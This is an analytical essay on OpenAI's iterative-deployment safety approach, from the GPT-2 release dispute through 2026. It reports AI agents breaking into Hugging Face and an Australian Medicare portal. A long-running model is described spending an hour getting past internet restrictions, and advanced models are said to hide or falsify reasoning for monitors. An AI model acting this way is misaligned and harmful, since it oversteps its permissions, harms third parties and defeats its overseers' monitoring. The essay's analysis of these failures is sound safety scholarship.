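OpenAI's 2025 statement gave GPT-2 as an example of the company's own past use of the discontinuous view. It said OpenAI had at first withheld the model because it treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution" relative to their apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in the release, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. He wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, and that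 none of the caution had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the original GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

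Over the following nine months OpenAI published the model in four sizes. It did this to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Some of the findings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | OpenAI's findings or reasons at the time |
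|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people to deceive and abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

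In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that its research partners' findings, or malicious use of the August version, could change the plan. This closely resembles iterative deployment, with a check before the final release. OpenAI's 2024 account also fits Brundage's. The company told the NTIA that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 would be useful for purposes such as phishing, had experimented with a staged release, and had published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. In 2025 it gave the explanation based on a discontinuous view of AGI.

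Some evidence also supports OpenAI's version. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, revising its original decision to withhold the model, so Brundage's "100%" is slightly overstated for February. OpenAI also hoped at the outset that its experiment would be a case study for later decisions about publishing AI research, which makes it a kind of rehearsal. But developers who expect steady progress have just as much reason to rehearse for stronger models.

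OpenAI seems to have edited the disputed passage. Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2 and had shown caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The later version uses "initially didn't release" and "outsized" instead. Adding "initially" makes the account more accurate, but OpenAI kept the explanation that Brundage rejected.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was moving towards a standard on which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and must otherwise keep releasing. When there is little evidence either way, a company following that standard releases its model, whereas it would wait if it required proof of safety. In February 2019 hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used GPT-2, so there could be no evidence of misuse. A company that required such evidence before withholding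 a model would have published the full version at once, and could not have taken the weights back if the worry about misuse had proved right. Mowshowitz made a similar argument, and added that this worry looks silly only in hindsight.

Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", even when a problem is not yet causing harm, so it did not adopt the standard that Brundage feared. But the only past release decision it criticised was one it now considered too cautious, and this imbalance was part of Brundage's complaint. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

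### Altman's restatement in 2026

In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that iterative deployment had been "quite controversial at the time" but was one of the company's best decisions and had become the industry standard.

The following April, Altman (2026) returned to GPT-2 in *Our principles*. He called the worry about releasing it "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited that worry with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This is close to Brundage's history and differs from OpenAI's 2025 account, which contrasted the company's handling of GPT-2 with iterative deployment. Altman also attributed the original caution to uncertainty about the model's effects on society and did not mention discontinuous progress. He and Brundage still disagreed about what to learn from the episode, because a worry can prove unfounded even if acting on it was sensible at the time.

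Altman sounded more cautious about the burden of proof than the 2025 statement did. He said minimising harm would mean "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty", and that OpenAI would relax its constraints as evidence came in. That puts the burden on whoever wants fewer constraints. But Altman was discussing how much freedom to give users, and did not set a rule for whether to release a model at all.

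He also gave more weight to society's role. People need time to understand each level of AI capability and fit it into their lives before the next one arrives, and no AI laboratory can provide every defence. For example, if a model made it easier to create a new pathogen, society would need countermeasures that work against any kind of pathogen. If models became better at hacking, companies would need to use them quickly to secure widely used software and critical infrastructure.

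Altman wrote that OpenAI did not intend iterative deployment as its "only safety strategy", and that it also had to make its systems safe and continue its technical work on alignment. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to make sure they had "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further, but he did not explain how they would know when a problem was sufficiently solved.

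## Whether lessons from current models carry over to stronger ones

OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative deployment depends on four premises, although the company never listed them as such:

- Capability grows in steps small enough to learn from.
- Lessons from one model hold for the next.
- Developers notice failures and can repair them.
- Safety learning keeps pace with capability.

The argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. A company could fix every fault in its current model and still be unprepared for the next one, which might fail in an unrelated way.

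The premises may also hold for one kind of risk but not another. The spammers who misused GPT-3 in 2020 would want much the same from a later model, so OpenAI's lessons about them should last. A model that misbehaves without anyone prompting it to may behave differently after the next round of training, and most of the dispute is about such models.

### The size of the steps

In 2018, Paul Christiano made the standard argument for gradual progress. People can usually build a crude version of a technology before a good one, and a crude AGI would have almost as much impact as a polished one. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

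*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the prediction in economic terms: world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. So even the gradual path, which people in the field call "slow takeoff", would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the name for this reason and recommends "smooth" instead.

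Christiano thought the best objection came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, but only humans do science. If AI made a similar leap, the version just before AGI would be of little use and give little warning. He found the comparison weak, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every model useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

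*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an outside attempt to state the strongest version of OpenAI's view. It concludes that the case is better than many people in AI safety assume. But OpenAI's approach requires both smooth progress and enough time for people to learn from each step before the next one.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that AI might soon do all AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better methods would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would find still better methods.

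Christiano thought that within six months of full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had in the nearly ten years since the development of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He gave these numbers as a rough indication of how worried he was and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates.

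The warning is consistent with what he argued in 2018. Nine years of progress in six months would be 18 times the old pace, and AI could still pass through every level of ability on the way. But to keep the steps in ability the same size, a developer that used to release a major model every six months would have to release one every ten days, which is too little time to study a model's effects on the public.

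Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that precautions that worked on one model can stop working on the next, even if nobody expects AI to leap from useless to self-improving overnight. He named GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the releases that had already felt like jumps, and expected the most important jumps to come later. Greater capability might make safety methods fail while also making those failures more dangerous.

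Steady improvement in a model can have sudden effects. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82%. A modest improvement at each step takes the model from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. If the task is breaking out of a secure test environment, the developer needs to track how often the model completes the whole task.

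OpenAI saw a change of this kind in 2026. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but a new model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it.

Developers can reply that they control the size of the steps. They can test a model at several points during training, widen access gradually, and slow down when a new ability appears. This reply holds as long as they can measure what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that measuring this is becoming harder as AI overtakes people at more and more skills. He described the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it, and expected capability jumps over the next few years to be at least as large as those of the past three.

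### Lessons from one model to the next

Safety methods have carried over before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began with simulated robots in 2017, and within five years researchers were using it to train language models to follow instructions. Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of advances the company had long worked on.

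In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the essay but doubted this claim. Mowshowitz thought Astra was better aligned in some ways and perhaps not in others, and wanted a more exact statement, such as that it misbehaves half as often in typical tasks. Calling a model "better aligned" in general does little to show which lessons carried over.

Pachocki called generalization, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training did not include, the fundamental challenge of alignment. He divided alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what people ask. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or conflicting or when someone is trying to manipulate it. An assistant that books the flight its user wanted shows goal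 alignment. If it finds another traveller's passport details while booking and leaves them alone without having a rule about passports, it also shows value alignment.

Pachocki mostly meant value alignment when he wrote about the long-term importance of alignment. Smarter models work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like their training, so developers find it harder to predict how the models will apply the values they learned. The models also increasingly deal with other AI systems, which are changing quickly too. They need to keep their values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

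He described two main ways of training for alignment, each with a known weakness. In one, an evaluator, usually another AI, scores a model's actions against written principles, and reinforcement learning rewards the actions that comply. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had learned a rule against manipulating people without the broader principle behind it. Pachocki wrote that they followed the rule but took other actions that went against the spirit of their values.

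The other method draws on what a model learned about good behaviour from the text it first trained on. Developers add text that encourages good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better examples it has seen. But if they then train it hard to achieve very difficult goals, the model may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Pachocki thought this had probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

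Developers could predict such failures if they had a good theory of generalization. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory one and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now it has to test each model to find these failures. He considered the ability to test alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

OpenAI's main bet for this testing has been to monitor the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that a model produces as it works through a problem. The company rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads it can spot the plan.

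Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the reasoning and the rest.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

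OpenAI developed this form of monitoring alongside its first reasoning models, so the method is a lesson from an earlier generation that now carries over less well. Pachocki did not think the problems were insurmountable, and hoped to combine reading a model's reasoning with direct monitoring of activity inside the network. Mowshowitz found him more optimistic than many others, and noted that he had not discussed whether changes in network design or the amount of text about monitoring now in training data had contributed to the problems.

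Lessons from current models often carry over to stronger ones, but no one can yet predict which ones will. OpenAI therefore has to check again with every new model, and its main tool for doing so is getting weaker.

### Noticing failures and repairing them

In most engineering, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth accepted that humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI alignment. He argued that AI is therefore most likely to kill people in cases where the process fails, so researchers should concentrate on those cases.

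Two of the causes were already familiar in 2022: AI might advance so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous design right, or a model might behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth spent most of his essay on simpler causes.

Lessons from current models may not carry over to stronger ones if people hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages without fixing the failures behind them. He thought training on human feedback has the same flaw, because it rewards a model for behavior whose problems its evaluators fail to notice. A 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues supports this on a small scale.

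Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. An AI could suggest the right questions, but someone would still have to judge its answers. If one AI warns of a danger and another denies it, people who know too little about the subject can't tell which is right, even after hearing them argue.

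Other harms are slow to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would not have revealed what decades of use did to people's health. Sometimes people also don't know what result they want. In an example Wentworth quoted from Christiano, a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Bob should vote for her.

These are good reasons to study such cases, but Wentworth chose the cases because trial and error fails in them, so they do not show how common such failures are. In practice, trial and error can also work partly, or for some faults and not others. Even if developers must get the first truly dangerous system right on the first attempt, they can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand.

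They cannot learn everything they need by running more tests, however. If a model completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that

failure rate < 3 / n

Ten thousand test runs without a failure support a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. That may be good enough for an assistant that drafts emails, but at that rate an agent that carries out ten million tasks could fail 3,000 times. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves no better when it is being tested, and both assumptions are in doubt.

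Even if deployment reveals a problem, the developer may not be able to fix it. Mowshowitz thought it would be strange for a company to respond to uncertainty about a model's safety by deploying it, especially if the company could not undo the deployment. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but can't recall one that has copied itself elsewhere.

Mowshowitz supported OpenAI's layered defences but expected the layers to fail together in a crisis, because the skills that let a model get past one layer would mostly let it get past the others. If training failed to make a model safe, he thought the other four layers (testing, safeguards during use, monitoring and investigation) might together amount to one extra chance at most.

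Mowshowitz also described how people could lose control even if no model misbehaves. Companies would take people out of a decision once those people no longer improved it, because their competitors were doing the same. Each change would make sense to the company that made it, but together the changes could leave people with little say over what happens. Iterative deployment relies on learning from failures, and in this case there might be no single failure to investigate.

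### The pace of safety learning

OpenAI's best reason to expect safety to keep up with capability is that the two have often advanced together. Pachocki gave the example of monitoring written reasoning, which became possible only when OpenAI built models that reason in writing. In 2025 OpenAI was also exploring ways to improve alignment by using more computing power, much as it does to make models more intelligent. If more capable AI also does better safety research, faster progress in capability could speed up safety too.

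OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safety is harder to measure than skills such as solving maths problems, and therefore harder to improve through training. Eighteen months later, Pachocki wrote that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Together, these statements suggest that capability will improve faster than safety unless developers deliberately work to prevent this. Pachocki warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence.

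He judged that no lab could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", but he did not call for all training to stop, and he allowed for a little more progress at full speed. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared minimum safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thought defenders had only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. Later they would need aligned AI to guard against rogue agents in real time and to invent protections against threats such as engineered pathogens. But he did not think this excused recklessness. A defensive model is useful only if it is aligned, so the argument for building one quickly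 depends on solving alignment, which speed makes harder.

Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of creating its successors. It was doing so partly to automate alignment research, and had prioritized this work over making its models better at mathematics. Mowshowitz would have preferred the opposite. They disagreed, as Leike and his critics had in 2023, over whether an automated researcher would help safety catch up or push capability further ahead.

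Developers can affect whether this premise holds, because they can slow capability growth. OpenAI did so twice in 2026 by pausing training. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, said it is hard to rely on every developer to slow down. Christiano likewise thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, but that leading developers could improve the situation a good deal on their own.

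### The long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI cited its employees' trial of the long-running model as evidence for iterative deployment. That model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company's usual tests, which had missed the model's failures, were designed for models that work for shorter periods.

In one case, the model was improving the training of a small language model for a public competition. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions said to post them publicly. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the open internet, then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. OpenAI found that controls that judge one action at a time can miss a series of steps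 that each look acceptable but lead to something no one would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, in the first several weeks, saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

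This is good evidence for iterative deployment, because people found the behaviour by using the model for real work while the harm was still small. Doing better on tests made from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

But the success depended on conditions that may not last. While getting around one safeguard, the model explained what it was doing and why, both to the user and in its written reasoning. A model that hid its intentions would have been much harder to learn from, and Pachocki expects written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence.

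OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other competitors had already seen it, and several successive record-breaking entries credited it. Publishing a better way to train a small language model does no harm, but if the model had posted a dangerous design, the withdrawal would have come too late.

The replays mostly tested whether OpenAI could catch failures it already knew about, and a model does not always repeat a misbehaviour when someone reruns the task. OpenAI warned that failures which tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex work. Because all the users were employees, the case supports careful trials inside a company more directly than it supports public release.

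### The Medicare breach

When OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, it did not know that another of its agents had already broken into an Australian government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public information.

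| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The direct harm seems to have been small. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that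 it should have responded better.

The breach does not contradict OpenAI's July account, which concerned employees' use of one model, whereas the agent in Australia was acting during internal training and evaluation. But it does show a weakness in the method. OpenAI watched the long-running model closely because it considered staff use a form of deployment, but it did not watch its training and evaluation runs closely enough to notice that an agent had broken into a government system.

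OpenAI eventually found the failure and could learn from it, but iterative deployment has to assume that developers notice failures in time. Forlini reported that OpenAI's agents had entered a growing list of systems without permission, and that in most cases neither OpenAI nor the victims knew until weeks or months later. OpenAI also discovered the Hugging Face hack only afterwards, because its monitoring and alarms were poor. It said it had since strengthened them.

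A delay of 54 days mattered little in this case. But if research ran 18 times as fast, as it could in Christiano's scenario, 54 days would bring more than two and a half years' worth of today's progress. OpenAI might then be learning about the failures of a model several generations out of date.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

By late 2026, some people at the leading companies doubted that the companies should release their strongest models at all. Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and researchers had found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control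 in internal tests. Some insiders believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

Some of the sources also said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the weakening Pachocki described had gone further in those models, and OpenAI could rely less on the openness that had made the long-running model easy to learn from.

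Without public feedback, a company would also find it harder to learn of rare failures. Suppose a model fails seriously once in a million tasks. Employees who give it 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the public gives it 100 million tasks, the failure will happen about 100 times. The company will probably learn of it, but by then the failure will have harmed people outside the company.

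A company can make up some of the difference by running more tasks itself, and OpenAI already had billions of internal runs to search through for the Medicare breach. It is harder to reproduce the variety of ways the public uses a model, which surprised OpenAI with GPT-3. Outsiders can also report harm that a company has missed or would rather not discuss, although the victims in the Medicare case didn't notice anything either.

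Internal use would not keep the risk inside the company either, as the breach in Australia had shown. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some people favoured a middle course, in which companies would keep their most capable models to themselves and offer outsiders products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. A company that did this would get feedback only about the uses it had chosen to offer. OpenAI had allowed for something similar in 2025.

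The public would also lose the chance to get used to each level of AI before the next arrived, and Altman had given this gradual adjustment as a main reason for iterative deployment. Companies might keep improving their internal models for years while the public used much weaker ones. If one of them then released its best model, or a rival released something equally capable, everyone else would face several generations of progress at once.

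## Why the four-year goal disappeared

OpenAI is not known to have publicly withdrawn its goal of solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027. In September 2026 the original announcement was still on its website, with no note that the plan had changed. The company does sometimes add such notes. In October 2025 it added one to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) because the post described an outdated corporate structure. Read literally, the four-year goal still had seven months left in December 2026.

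In May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for its four-year goal of solving superintelligence alignment. When it described its approach to safety in March 2025, it left the goal out and did not explain why. The evidence consists of OpenAI's reasons for its newer approach, events inside the company, and motives that outsiders have inferred. The inferred motives are the weakest evidence because the same events usually fit several of them.

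### OpenAI's stated reasons

In 2025 OpenAI argued that progress was continuous and that nobody could predict every alignment problem from theory. It also said it wanted to learn from real use how to make its new reasoning models safe. These are reasons to learn through deployment, but they don't explain why OpenAI couldn't also have a deadline, as it did in 2023.

Altman and Brockman had made a similar argument ten months earlier, in their public reply to Leike's resignation. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* quoted them as saying that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". They also wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models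 it was developing and do less theoretical work on future ones.

OpenAI's leaders were therefore defending something like the 2025 approach within days of the team disbanding. But the company had already written about a tight feedback loop in February 2023, before it set the four-year goal, so the wording isn't evidence of when anyone changed their mind.

### The end of the Superalignment team

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and gave him the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part, and Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats, as two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a letter to Altman.

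The directors' complaints were about honesty and oversight. Natasha McCauley, one of the four, later testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the board and Altman fell out over the four-year goal.

The goal still lost its most powerful supporter because of the crisis. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in running the team after Thanksgiving, although according to some reports he led it remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, Leike was the team's only working leader for more than half of its ten months.

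Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. CNN (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also reported his complaint that OpenAI was putting too little computing power into learning to control AI much smarter than people. In the posts that CNN and Axios quoted, Leike did not call the goal mistaken or the deadline unrealistic.

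Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it. In their longer reply, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. It said it was integrating their work more deeply with the rest of its research, and that this had begun "weeks ago". If so, the integration started before Leike resigned, and his resignation cannot have been the original reason for it.

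In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that critics saw the reorganisation as another sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across other teams. According to Axios, the companies argued that safety work benefits from happening throughout an organisation, while critics replied that a dedicated team is better at securing resources and a say in decisions.

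A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can find its faults early. But a team building this year's model has little reason to spend its time on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. After OpenAI merged the Superalignment team into the rest of its research, no group's main job was to meet the 2027 deadline.

According to Fortune (2024), more researchers had left by August 2024, including Collin Burns, lead author of the weak-to-strong experiments, and John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over Leike's role.

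### The promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team all told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. Its share came from the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Teams could ask for extra processors between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

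According to one source, OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the promised 20%, so it could have provided the computing power on very different schedules. The table shows three, as shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
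| 20% in total, mostly at the end (one example) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

Kahn's sources establish that the team did not get 20% in its first year, but not whether it got 5%. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it could not have broken the promise by May 2024. Providing it late would have made some sense, because the plan was to run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power near the end. But that would not explain why executives refused the team's smaller requests at the start.

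In July 2024, US senators wrote to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). According to VentureBeat, Altman then wrote that OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety research. The company told the senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across OpenAI, not just one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman's version of the pledge, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than safety research. For example, work to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice would count towards Altman's version but not the original.

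Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The agreements gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet, so their silence is not evidence that they disagreed with Leike.

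### Other teams that OpenAI closed or reorganised

OpenAI later closed two other teams whose names are easy to confuse with Superalignment, and reorganised a third group that works on catastrophic risk.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Technical research on aligning superintelligence | OpenAI moved its staff into other research teams in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the concentration of power in a few companies | OpenAI began winding it down in October 2024 |
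| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission to the public and its own staff | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks, and designing ways to contain them | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Miles Brundage left OpenAI as its AGI Readiness team was closing. TechYes' *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) quoted him as writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had told her at the end of 2024 that it would close both her team and Superalignment, but reports from May 2024 show that Superalignment had already ended by then.

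In September 2024, four months after Superalignment ended, Altman named Joshua Achiam head of the new Mission Alignment team. Despite the timing, the team was not really Superalignment's successor. Its job was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A TechCrunch report quoted on the website Ftrain similarly described its work as communication. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" when the team closed.

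The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as a team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) summarised the Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded" the team, and that the leaders for each subject reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that different people are responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overall view.

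These changes show that OpenAI often preferred to spread safety work across the company. But none of the other three teams had the job of aligning superintelligence, so the changes don't show what happened to the four-year goal.

### Motives that outsiders inferred

After the team ended, OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, and halted training twice in 2026. These actions count against the bluntest explanation for the team's end, published in Lawfare, that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic AI risk seriously. A company that had stopped worrying about catastrophe would have little reason to keep such a policy. The explanation could still be correct for 2024 if later events revived the company's concern.

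The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* suggested that OpenAI may have overestimated the risk of AGI. If so, the company might have dropped the goal because it seemed less urgent. But in March 2025 OpenAI still expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years and still listed the loss of human control among the dangers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, complained that OpenAI's 2025 statement left out important alignment considerations the company had previously acknowledged. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI asked OpenAI to take responsibility for proving the assumptions behind its plan. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's argument, but the company could have left those considerations out for many reasons.

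Dropping the deadline also benefited OpenAI, since few people will hold it to a date it no longer mentions. According to TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'*, the softer language of Altman's 2026 principles similarly gives OpenAI more room for manoeuvre. This benefit does not prove that OpenAI dropped the date for that reason.

### How the dates limit the explanations

A good explanation should identify a cause that came before the change. It should also imply other facts that appear in the record. The dates already rule out some explanations.

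| Possible cause | When it happened | Compared with the July 2023 goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 7 months before |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI | January 2023 | 6 months before |
| Reasoning models give their first promising results | Mid-2023 | About the same time |
| Sutskever stops working at OpenAI | November 2023 | 4 months after |
| Leike resigns | May 2024 | 10 months after |

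OpenAI set the four-year goal after it had released ChatGPT and accepted Microsoft's investment. Neither event by itself can explain why the company later dropped the goal, unless its effects took time to build up.

### ChatGPT and reasoning models

Releasing ChatGPT gave OpenAI far more experience of how the public uses AI, and may well have made the company more confident in learning through deployment. But OpenAI had endorsed gradual deployment by February 2023 and still set the four-year goal that July. If OpenAI learned from ChatGPT that such goals were useless, it must have done so after July 2023, and it should be able to describe what it learned. In 2025, the company used ChatGPT's release only to illustrate how people with different expectations had judged it, and did not claim that the release had changed its own view of deadlines.

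The arrival of reasoning models fits the dates better, since the first results came at about the time of the announcement. OpenAI also mentioned these models when it explained its approach in 2025. Researchers could monitor the models' written reasoning, which could explain why those at OpenAI turned to studying the models they had.

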